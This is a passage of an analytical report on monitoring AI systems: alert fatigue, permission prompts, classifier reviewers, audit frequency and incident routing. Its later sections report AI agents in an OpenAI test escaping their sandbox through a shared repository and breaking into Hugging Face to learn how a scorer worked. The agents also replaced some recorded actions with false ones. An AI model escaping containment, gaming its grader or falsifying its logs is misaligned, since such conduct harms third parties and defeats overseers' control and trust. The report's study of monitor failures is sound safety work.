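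Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. At that rate, three more reminders per visit would reduce acceptance by about two-thirds, since 0.7³ is 0.34. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

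Ancker and colleagues also looked for desensitisation, in which people respond less to the same alert over time. They found no consistent decline in responses to six newly introduced reminders. Six is a small sample, though, and they cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

These results fit both overload and distrust, because a clinician who gets more reminders has less time for each, and a repeated reminder is less likely to contain anything new. The study was also observational, so clinicians with many reminders may have differed in other ways. A randomised trial that Ancker and colleagues cite gives firmer evidence of overload. Researchers sent health workers public health messages by email, fax or text, and each additional message per week reduced the odds of remembering a message's content by 41%.

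A doctor can override a warning without missing anything. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 warnings. Yet the most common reasons they gave were that they would follow the warning's advice, either by monitoring the patient (33%) or by adjusting the dose (27.1%). Many other overrides are probably correct because the warning is irrelevant. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, reviewers considered only 28 (7.3%) of 382 warnings clinically relevant, all of them from types that doctors often overrode.

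Doctors also keep responding to warnings that tell them something specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about patients whose genes make them process certain painkillers slowly. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 warnings, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024. They accepted 40% of the warnings for patients who had taken such painkillers before, compared with 96% for all other patients, as calculated from the study's figures. The doctors probably had reason to think that a patient who had already taken the drug could tolerate it.

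A developer that measures only how often reviewers dismiss alerts can't tell whether they are dismissing the right ones. A dismissal rate of 95% is good if 95% of the alerts are false and those are the ones reviewers dismiss. To find out, someone has to re-examine a sample of the dismissed alerts.

### Security analysts and "false" alarms

Computer security analysts, who investigate alarms that software raises about an organisation's network, have a job closer to transcript review. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 at seven security operations centres. Fourteen of those surveyed agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alarms that were false, and he added that the team still had to look at all of them.

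The interviews showed that most of these alarms were what the analysts called benign triggers, rather than real mistakes by the software. For example, a tool may correctly detect an outdated version of Java that the company has decided to keep. Analysts need to know the organisation well to recognise such cases. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them.

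Monitors of AI models presumably also flag many benign transcripts. When a security company uses a model to test its own systems, the transcripts contain real attacks, so even a better classifier would flag them. The reviewer needs to know who the customer is and what it has permission to do, which the transcript may not show.

People who distrust alarms sometimes pass them on anyway. Some analysts who worked for outside clients said they passed on nearly everything suspicious because they feared looking incompetent or having to pay a fine if they missed an attack. This protects the analyst, but the client then has to sort the false alarms from the real ones.

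Alahmadi and colleagues did not measure how many attacks the analysts missed, and they recruited participants through senior contacts. They also note an earlier interview study in which practitioners did not consider false positives a significant problem. Some of this disagreement may arise because people differ on whether benign triggers count as false positives.

In a later field study, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security centre real alarms from their workplace. The employees correctly judged whether an alarm was a real problem 83% of the time, but hardly ever gave a correct justification. If they mostly relied on familiarity, they might do much worse with an unfamiliar attack. A verdict without a sound reason is also hard for a colleague to check.

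### Users who approve an agent's actions

Users of AI agents review alerts too. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Most commands are harmless, so most requests for permission amount to false alerts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests.

That figure doesn't prove that users are careless, since at least 97% of the commands may well be safe. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are stronger evidence. By June 2026, nearly half of the active command-line users had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

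Anthropic also tested people's attention. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier decides whether a command may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
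|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Tiredness or experience could explain the drop, since the testers had by then seen dozens of harmless requests. But the drop accounts for only a small part of the problem, because even early on they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands.

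When a user is asked to approve an agent's commands, distrust of the requests and over-reliance on the agent are especially hard to separate because both encourage approval. The user may approve a command because the requests have always been pointless or because the agent has always behaved well. For someone reviewing a monitor's alerts, the two lead to different actions. Distrust would lead the reviewer to dismiss an alert, while over-reliance on the monitor might lead them to wrongly ban a customer.

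The testers had no projects of their own at stake, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic also published the results in an announcement that it was making auto mode the default. It also compared real sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But the comparison was not randomised, and users who choose auto mode may give the agent different work.

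Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of single commands. They evidently read plans more closely, perhaps because there are fewer of them and each one affects the whole task. But people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the higher rejection rate doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous plan.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

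The most obvious remedy is to reduce the number of alerts, but a lower override rate afterwards does not show that reviewers have become more attentive. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug warnings, after which the share that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86%. The share they accepted doubled, from 7% to 14%. However, this would also happen if the hospital removed half of the warnings, all of which the pharmacists always overrode, and the pharmacists paid no more attention to the rest. A better test would be to count how many important warnings the pharmacists acted on before and after the change.

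Another approach is to sort alerts into tiers and interrupt people only for the serious ones. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review of drug safety research, reports that this has proved feasible at single hospitals. It reports the same for requiring doctors to justify overriding a serious warning and for using machine learning to suppress warnings that a particular doctor tends to ignore. That last method could be dangerous in transcript review, because a reviewer's bad habits would become part of the filter. Tiering also probably means that people respond less to the lower-tier alerts. In *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools*, health workers responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that did not.

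The experiments by Manzey and colleagues support giving people a way to check an alert. Alahmadi and colleagues propose that alarms should also come with an explanation of why they went off and context about the organisation, but they based these requirements on interviews and did not test them. For an AI monitor, this could mean showing the reviewer the passage that caused the alert, the rule it may have broken and what the customer normally does.

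Telling reviewers how often an alert is right may help a little. In Schuler's experiments, people who had this information adjusted their behaviour slightly faster than those who didn't. The wording also matters. Schuler cites a study in which 48 doctors had to work out how likely a patient with a positive test was to have a disease. They succeeded in 10% of cases when they received probabilities and in 46% when they received counts of patients. So showing reviewers "8 of the last 100 alerts like this were real" is probably better than showing them a list of error rates.

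Schuler's participants also learned after every trial whether they had been right, and their behaviour moved towards the best strategy. His experiments varied the alarms' accuracy and the information participants had about that accuracy, so they do not isolate the effect of feedback. Transcript reviewers would get much less feedback, because a wrongly banned customer may complain but a scammer they missed will not.

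Planted test cases have mainly been used to measure reviewers' attention. They might also improve it, because they raise the share of alerts that are true. To raise that share from 8% to 25% in the earlier example, a developer would have to plant about 240 harmful transcripts a day, which would add 20 hours of review. The transcripts would also have to look genuine, or reviewers would learn to recognise them.

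Rotating reviewers would probably achieve less. If a fresh person had taken over every few dozen requests, the refusal rate in Anthropic's study might have stayed near 17% instead of falling to 5%, but reviewers would still have approved most of the dangerous commands.

### An AI model as the first reviewer

Alternatively, an AI model could read the alerts first, since it doesn't get tired. In the experiment, auto mode's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Developers can also correct a model's weaknesses more easily than those of a large group of people. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode's classifier and gave Anthropic examples of what got through. After Anthropic improved the classifier, its miss rate across all of Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

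Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version with two stages. The first stage decided quickly and had instructions to block when in doubt. The second reasoned carefully about whatever the first had flagged.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless commands wrongly blocked, of 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of an agent exceeding its instructions missed, of 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
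| Synthetic attempts to leak data missed, of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alerts, far more than most remedies for human reviewers could. It also discarded about one in nine of the real cases that the first stage had caught. The overall miss rate was 17%, but with only 52 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. Adding a second stage can't lower the miss rate, because it can't recover anything that the first one missed.

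Both stages used the same model and nearly the same instructions, so they were likely to share some errors. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up" some proposed code as permission to overwrite the project's history. Running the same model a third time would probably not help. Anthropic did hide the agent's own messages from the classifier, so that the agent could not directly influence the classifier's judgment. The classifier did worse when it could read those messages and the results of the agent's tool calls.

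People can also make the same errors as an AI reviewer. The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent of auto mode's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused only six. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognise as dangerous, so adding the testers' judgment to auto mode's would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught only from 89% to 89.6%.

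People may also make poor use of a reliable tool. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants tried to detect a signal with help from a fairly accurate aid that also indicated how certain each judgment was. They worked less efficiently than pairs of people did because they combined the aid's advice poorly with their own judgment, mainly by using the aid too little. A reviewer who often overrules a good AI model could therefore make the results worse.

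An AI first reviewer also changes what people see. Anthropic's researchers read only about 50 transcripts a week from its internal pipeline, few enough to read properly, and rely on the software to screen the rest. Most of the alerts that reach them will be real problems if the filters work well, and Schuler's results suggest that the researchers will then check less. If the filters discard a whole category of problem, the researchers may see no sign of it, just as nobody reading the pipeline's output would have known about the deleted computing jobs.

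The random samples that Anthropic's Safeguards team reads give some protection against this, but only for accounts the model has already flagged. Anyone who samples the other accounts has to stay attentive even though nearly everything they read will be harmless.

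## When is real-time checking worth its cost?

Software can check a record the moment it appears, but that speed costs money and is wasted if nobody would act on the result before the next morning. *Feasibility and Economics of Continuous Assurance* (Alles, Kogan and Vasarhelyi, 2002) argues that demand drives continuous assurance, and that auditors should not continuously check everything they can.

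Demand for real-time checking depends on what people can do with the results. A bank that may call in a loan when the borrower's cash falls below an agreed level can use a daily figure, while an insurer that sets its premium once a year has much less use for one. Weak demand would help explain why most of the companies without continuous auditing in the 2011 survey by Gonzalez and colleagues had not looked into it.

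### Opinions that stay in force

A conventional audit opinion covers a period that has ended, so someone who reads it eight months later has to guess whether it still holds. An "evergreen" opinion stands until something overturns it, such as the discovery that an important control has failed, so people can treat it as current whenever they read it.

An evergreen opinion saves the auditor from repeatedly writing new reports, but it also means that the absence of flags counts as evidence that nothing is wrong. If the monitor breaks down, it raises no flags and the company looks healthy. An evergreen opinion that relied on flags from Anthropic's biology classifiers would have stood throughout the eleven months when those classifiers were not running on the company's contractor platforms. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), an untested proposal for evaluating AI systems, has a sensible rule that if nobody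 monitors something, the absence of a signal leaves its safety unresolved.

### How often should a check run?

The IIA says automated tests of controls can be effective without running in real time. It advises auditors to decide how often to run them by considering risk, the business cycle, how long the tools take to set up, and how closely management already monitors the controls. For example, tests for duplicate payments might run daily, payroll tests every pay period, and purchase-card tests monthly, after the card companies issue their statements. Auditors can check changes to automated controls whenever the IT department releases new software, since these controls rarely change at other times.

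A simple formula, offered here only as an illustration, shows how risk and cost combine. Problems arise at a rate of λ per day, and each does h dollars of damage per day until someone finds and stops it. One pass of the check costs c, and a pass runs every T days. A problem is equally likely to start at any time between two passes, so it lasts T/2 days on average. This gives:

average cost per day = c/T + λhT/2

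Running the check more often raises the cost of checking, c/T, and reduces the damage, λhT/2. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at:

T = √(2c / λh)

If a pass costs $1,000, a problem arises every ten days on average (λ = 0.1), and each does $50,000 of damage a day, the best interval between passes is √0.4 = 0.63 days, or about 15 hours.

| Time between passes | Checking, per day | Damage, per day | Total, per day |
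|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $24,000 | $104 | $24,104 |
| About 15 hours | $1,581 | $1,581 | $3,162 |
| 1 day | $1,000 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| 1 week | $143 | $17,500 | $17,643 |

In this example, checking every hour is more wasteful than checking once a week. If a pass cost only $10, the best interval would fall to about an hour and a half.

Nobody knows λ or h exactly, but rough guesses are good enough for the formula. Someone who estimates the damage at a quarter of its true value will choose an interval twice as long as the best one, which raises the total cost by only 25%.

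However, the damage may fall on people outside the company. A company that bears a quarter of the damage and considers only its own costs will check half as often as would be best for everyone. If it bears 1%, it will check about every six days, and the total cost to everyone will be five times as high as necessary. Customers, insurers or regulators may therefore have to demand more frequent checks.

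The formula also assumes that every pass finds every problem. If each pass has an independent 50% chance of finding a given problem, the problem lasts 1.5T on average and the best interval falls to about nine hours. But if the monitor misses the same problem every time, running it more often doesn't help, and the money would be better spent on a different monitor.

### Harm that happens at once

When an agent deletes the only copy of a customer's database, all the damage happens immediately. No later check can reduce it, however short the interval, so the developer has to block the action before it runs.

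Blocking imposes costs on people who have done nothing wrong. If a check delays each of 10 million requests a day by half a second, users wait nearly 1,400 hours a day in total. The check will also stop some legitimate work. Suppose that a wrong stop costs w and a harmful action costs H. Ignoring the delay, blocking is worthwhile if the probability that the action is harmful is greater than:

w / (w + H)

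If wrongly stopping an action costs $20 (w) and a deletion costs $100,000 (H), the threshold for stopping an action is a 0.02% probability of harm, so it would be worth wrongly stopping almost 5,000 actions to prevent one such deletion. For a harm of $50, the threshold is 29%. The low threshold only makes sense if the user can't override the block with a click, because after thousands of false alarms they will learn to override it without looking.

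Sometimes a developer can make the harm reversible instead of making the check faster. If deleted files stay in a holding area for a week, a nightly review is soon enough to save them. Anthropic's review of infrastructure code has a similar advantage because it happens before a change takes effect. Srivastava proposes sorting an agent's actions into those with no outside effect, those software can reverse automatically, those that take effort or compensation to reverse, and those nobody can reverse. The operator then decides which classes need a person's approval.

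### Finding a problem is not stopping it

In the example with a 15-hour interval, staff stop each problem as soon as the monitor finds it. If they instead need three days to respond, the extra damage averages λh × 3, or $15,000 a day. That is nearly five times the combined cost of the checks and the damage before detection. Responding one day faster would save $5,000 a day, more than the $3,162 a day that free and instant detection would save.

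Srivastava expresses the share of failures contained as d × t × c, where d is the probability that the monitor detects a failure, t is the probability that someone then intervenes in time, and c is the probability that a timely intervention contains the failure (not the cost of a pass). If nobody ever intervenes in time, the share is zero, however good the detection. With hypothetical values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, it is 36%. Perfect detection would raise it only to 40%, while raising t to 0.9 instead would bring it to 65%.

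The share of harm prevented may differ from the share of failures contained. If the monitor mostly catches failures that would have been harmless anyway, the product overstates the monitor's usefulness. An average can also hide the worst days. Srivastava points out that many failures with one cause may arrive together and be more than the team can handle, even if it copes easily with the usual number.

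### Blocking, later review and the study of trends

The best time to check an AI model depends on how quickly the harm happens and how much evidence the monitor needs to recognise it.

| When the check happens | Most useful for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Before the action runs | Irreversible harm that is visible in a single request or action | Delay and wrongly stopped work |
| Minutes or hours later | Harm that continues or repeats until someone stops it | Staff must be available to respond |
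| Every week or month | Gradual changes across many sessions | Harm continues in the meantime |

A developer may be able to review stored transcripts often without spending much more. Reading 10 million transcripts takes about the same computing power whether the software reads them in hourly batches or all at once overnight. In the formula, c should therefore include only the extra cost of another pass, such as starting the software and having someone ready to deal with the results. Once the software is running, the main expense of quick review is often paying staff to be on duty at night.

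Waiting also gives the monitor more evidence. A check on a single click can't identify a click farm, but a review of the account a few hours later can, possibly before most of the fraud has happened. When Kogan and colleagues corrected errors in purchasing data on the same day, later checks also became more accurate, which is another reason to keep the delay short.

Gradual changes take longer to detect. For example, a small daily shortfall in deliveries may be clear only in the weekly totals. Running the daily test every hour would mostly add false alerts.

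Speed was not the main problem in some of the worst known cases. One of the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations went undetected for about three months. A nightly scan that covered those transcripts and recognised the behaviour would have found it within a day. Scanning every minute could have saved only a few hours beyond that, so a developer with large gaps in its coverage should probably close them before making its checks faster.

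### How often should auditors return?

An outside auditor has to decide how often to re-examine each conclusion about a developer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the frequency to how fast the subject changes. Auditors would assess governance, safety culture and incident-handling procedures in depth once or twice a year, because these change slowly. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would trigger a review. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the model's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it.

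Speed of change corresponds roughly to λ in the formula but leaves out h. A rare but disastrous failure of the release process could matter far more than frequent changes to a minor setting. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the frequency of checks should probably also depend on the effect on risk and the remaining uncertainty.

Srivastava starts from the consequences instead. His top tier covers serious consequences where the safeguards are unproven, the evidence is out of date, or harm might occur before anyone detects it. Software would check the signals daily, people would review them weekly, and the operator would retest the safeguards monthly and renew the system's authorisation at least every 90 days. In the lowest tier, the signals get a monthly check, and human review and retesting happen once a year. He calls these intervals illustrative defaults and has no data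 showing that they work better than others.

Deep audits are too expensive to repeat often. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that even a basic audit lasting a few weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000. If c is $450,000 and a serious problem arises every 100 days, the formula gives a quarterly audit when such a problem does about $11,000 of damage a day, and a yearly one when it does about $700. These figures assume that only the audit would find the problem. If the developer's own monitoring finds most problems within a day, the audit prevents much less damage and can be less frequent, as the IIA advises.

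### Which changes should void an earlier conclusion?

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They propose "live certification", in which each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changes materially, the certificate is flagged or downgraded until an auditor has reviewed it. An evergreen opinion could work the same way, lapsing when the system changes as well as when something goes wrong.

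According to Brundage and colleagues, organisations with an information security certificate must keep their controls working and correct weaknesses as conditions change. An aviation company must seek an amendment to its approval if a change means it no longer meets the requirements. Financial auditors have thresholds for materiality, meaning how large an error must be before it matters to people who rely on the accounts. AI systems may change much more often, though, and their behaviour can shift gradually. There is no agreement yet on how much an AI model must change before it needs a new certificate.

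If every new model voided every conclusion, auditors might never catch up. If a developer released a model every 60 days and each new audit took 40, the developer would have a valid certificate only a third of the time.

Srivastava therefore proposes voiding evidence selectively. Each piece of evidence comes with a list of the components it depends on, including the model, prompt, tools, permissions and monitoring settings. The effect of a change on a piece of evidence depends on how large the change is and how much the evidence relies on the changed component.

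| How much the evidence depends on the component | Very small change ("patch") | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Void |
| Somewhat ("relevant") | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly ("peripheral") | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence that needs a retest can support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but nobody may use it for new decisions, such as giving the agent more authority.

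Under this scheme, a new model would void a finding that an agent rarely tries to get around permission checks, because that finding is about the model's behaviour. It would probably also void an estimate of how many such attempts the monitor catches, since the new model may disguise or describe them differently. A change to the monitor would void that estimate too. Evidence that staff respond to alerts within an hour could remain valid under a new model, though someone should review it if the new model triggers many more alerts.

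The results depend heavily on who fills in the list. Srivastava's example is an invented customer service agent that can issue refunds. One claim is that a server rejects any refund above the limit, whatever the model writes. Yet he lists the evidence for this claim as critically dependent on the model, so a major model update voids it. Another auditor could reasonably call the dependence slight, because the server does not rely on the model's judgment, and would then only review the evidence after such an update.

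The size of a change is also hard to judge in advance. For example, the instruction for Claude Code to write less looked minor, and only a broader set of tests revealed the harm it had done. A developer could reduce the risk of misjudging a change by running a fixed set of tests after every change, however small, and treating any change that clearly alters the results as major.

Many small changes can also add up to a large one without any of them triggering a retest. Srivastava leaves this case out of his model and suggests that organisations set a limit on the total change. It would also help to compare the current system with the one the auditors originally tested, not just with last week's version. Srivastava gives each piece of evidence a date by which someone must review it, even if nobody has recorded a change.

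## Who should receive an alert, and when does it become a reportable incident?

An alert is useful only if it reaches someone who can act on it. Siemens had to decide who should receive alerts in one of the first working tests of automated control checks. Alles, Brennan and colleagues built this pilot in the company's US internal IT audit department, first reported it in 2006, and describe it in *Continuous Monitoring of Business Process Controls* (2018).

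The system monitored controls. For example, it might check that the company's business software still required a second person to approve a large order. It ran independently of that software and could read its data but not change anything. The team followed Siemens's existing audit programme closely to save time and money, and concluded that people greatly underestimate how much of an auditor's work can be written as formal rules. They still had to reorganise the programme to separate the parts that could be written that way from those that needed a person's judgment.

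Alert floods were one of the main problems in continuous auditing. A single cause can set off many control alerts. Suppose an administrator relaxes a password rule on 40 systems, and the monitor checks each system every night. Until somebody changes the rule back, it will raise 40 alerts a night, or 1,200 in a month. All of these alerts are correct, but people may switch them off because there are so many. Best and colleagues heard that people also switch alerts off when staff across the whole company ignore a policy. The company then gets no alerts about its most widespread problem.

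Alles and colleagues dealt with floods of alerts by arranging them in a hierarchy and choosing recipients by role. In the password example, the 40 alerts could be grouped under one alert about the changed rule. The administrator who can fix the rule would receive that alert, and the auditor would receive it only if it stayed open.

People in different roles can also follow the same problem at different levels. Best and colleagues give the example of a company that trains its staff to recognise scam emails and tests them with fake ones. The heads of IT and human resources might follow everyone who missed the training or failed the last two tests. The board would get an alert only if more than 5% of employees had not passed the training and the last five tests.

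Siemens later began to install monitoring across the company, covering 1,300 business units in 190 countries, according to Treasury & Risk's *Raising Red Flags* (2008). If each unit produced one false alert a day and each took five minutes to review, a central team would need about 14 people just to dismiss them. Local managers would have to handle most alerts. An executive at the software's supplier suggested that such monitoring might have prevented Siemens's corruption scandal, but he had a commercial interest in saying so. Routing alerts by role fails if the person in that role is involved in the wrongdoing, so serious alerts need a second recipient outside the business unit.

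Each alert needs an owner, a deadline and a recorded outcome, whoever receives it. Best and colleagues recommend naming an owner for every automated test, because people may otherwise ignore its alerts. One interviewee used service desk tickets so that somebody had to explain what they had done about each exception. A deadline lets the software pass a neglected alert to someone more senior. If the reviewer records a reason for closing an alert, a colleague can check the decision later. Six interviews can't establish that these arrangements reduce harm, but the arrangements take little effort.

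### From a flagged transcript to a closed case

Suppose a monitor flags a customer at nine in the morning for asking a model to write 200 versions of a text message. Each version says a parcel is waiting and asks the reader to pay a small fee through a link. A developer could handle the alert in eight steps.

| Step | Owner and deadline | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | Reviewer, 30 minutes | The link leads to a copy of a delivery company's website, so this is a scam |
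| Judge severity and reversibility | Reviewer, same 30 minutes | Moderate harm, but victims may not get their money back |
| Contain | Reviewer, immediately | Account suspended |
| Preserve evidence | Reviewer, same morning | Copies of the transcripts, account details and monitor version |
| Look for similar cases | Investigator, one day | Eleven more accounts used the same link, three of them unflagged |
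| Escalate | Team leader, one day | Treated as an organised group, with a senior investigator in charge |
| Report | Legal staff, two days | Delivery company and website host informed; no legal duty to tell a regulator |
| Correct | Monitor's owner, two weeks | New version of the monitor catches the three missed accounts |

The order of these steps can change. If the harm may be irreversible, the reviewer should contain it before being certain, since staff can restore a wrongly suspended account within minutes. If the developer deletes transcripts after 30 days, the reviewer urgently needs to preserve the evidence. If the reviewer finds at the first step that the delivery company itself is testing its customers' awareness of scams, the case ends there, but the reviewer should still record why.

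The search for similar cases matters most in this example because it links one small scam to an organised group. It also gives the developer some evidence of what its monitor misses. The monitor flagged nine of the twelve accounts, or 75%. Its sensitivity to other scams is probably lower, since the investigator found these accounts by their resemblance to one the monitor had already flagged.

### What OpenAI noticed before the Hugging Face break-in

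In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can exploit security flaws, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off some safeguards. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they used an internal software repository to exchange messages and get online.

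Almost everything known about who noticed the problem inside the company comes from the technical report that OpenAI published that August.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym and the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
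| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator access to the repository | They took it offline and revoked credentials; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | The security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials | OpenAI stopped the tests, and on 20 July connected them to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

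The security tool had flagged the agents two weeks before the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. The people who investigated understood roughly what was going on, but they had no rule requiring them to stop the test. A more precise monitor or a better-rested reviewer would not necessarily have helped, because the alert was real and somebody had read it.

Poor routing also contributed. By early July, at least two groups had seen the message board, but the leaders of the response on 5 July did not know what the board meant. Their teams confirmed the intrusion, contained it and preserved the evidence, but did not connect it with what colleagues had seen in May. They fixed the flaw the agents had used, and by 8 July the agents had found another way out. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published with the technical report, acknowledges that some early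 signals "should have triggered an earlier response", where the technical report has "could".

All three alerts, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on weekends. The agents also moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that severe ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

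On 19 July, the security tool raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents had read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors.

OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is defining who can stop a test and who can approve a restart, and is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

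This reverses the default of 27 June, when the test continued unless somebody saw a need to stop it. On 19 July, a pause at 12:33 would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets, if it covered every test involved. Even so, agents can do a lot in half an hour. On 11 July, Hugging Face's credentials were posted on the message board just 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak of its internal data.

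OpenAI was not running its monitors of agents' reasoning on these tests. The company says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight, and the page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test.

### What outside investigators found

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI for METR. The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

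Many of the agents had impossible tasks. They had worked out how to produce the expected answers, but believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained those answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and passed.

METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's detection and response, so its findings neither confirm nor contradict the company's account of who knew what. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity, and in about 7% the agents had replaced some of the recorded actions with false ones, apparently as small experiments. The investigators did not have time to read everything by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, and found that it often adopted the point of view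 of the agents it was reading about.

No single transcript could reveal an attack on this scale. Hugging Face (2026) reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which achieved nothing, and said it had to connect thousands of weak signals from several systems. According to SANS's *SEC536*, a security course page, each of the agents' early probes fell below the threshold for escalation. An escalation rule should therefore count related alerts together. For example, ten minor alerts from one test in a day could go to the person who would receive a single severe alert.

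Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because the safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. A company should check before an incident that its investigation tools will accept this kind of material.

### When OpenAI did not call the police

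In another case, OpenAI had to decide whether to report a user to the police. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in western Canada, killed eight people and injured about 25 before killing herself, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to a Canadian minister. An automated system had detected the account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had violated the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that its rules required for a police referral.

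OpenAI staff considered referring the Tumbler Ridge suspect's ChatGPT account to police, according to CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). Particle.news' *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police* cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees debated it after several days of chats describing gun violence. Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting, according to Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

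As in the June alert about ExploitGym, the software flagged a real problem and people examined it. They then applied a rule that set the threshold for further action too high, at least in hindsight. Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police would have had to act on it and keep their attention on it for more than seven months.

OpenAI has since loosened its referral criteria, so a user may now meet them without discussing a target, a means and a time. Experts in mental health and behaviour now help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

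O'Leary dated the work on these criteria to "several months" before her letter of 26 February, so at least some of it probably preceded the attack. A developer that changes its criteria can re-examine the most serious cases it closed under the old ones. Such a review might have brought this account back to someone's attention in time, but O'Leary didn't mention one in her letter.

The ban also failed to keep the attacker off ChatGPT. She had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). OpenAI has promised to get better at detecting banned users who return and to periodically review the thresholds of its automated systems.

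OpenAI also seems to have had no contact at the Canadian police. According to SeekYourSounds' *Tumbler Ridge school shooter ChatGPT account banned*, the company had an already scheduled meeting with provincial officials the day after the shooting and did not mention the account. The province says OpenAI asked it for the police's contact details the next day. O'Leary promised to set up direct contacts. A developer can look up these details in advance for every country where it has many users.

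### What developers must report by law

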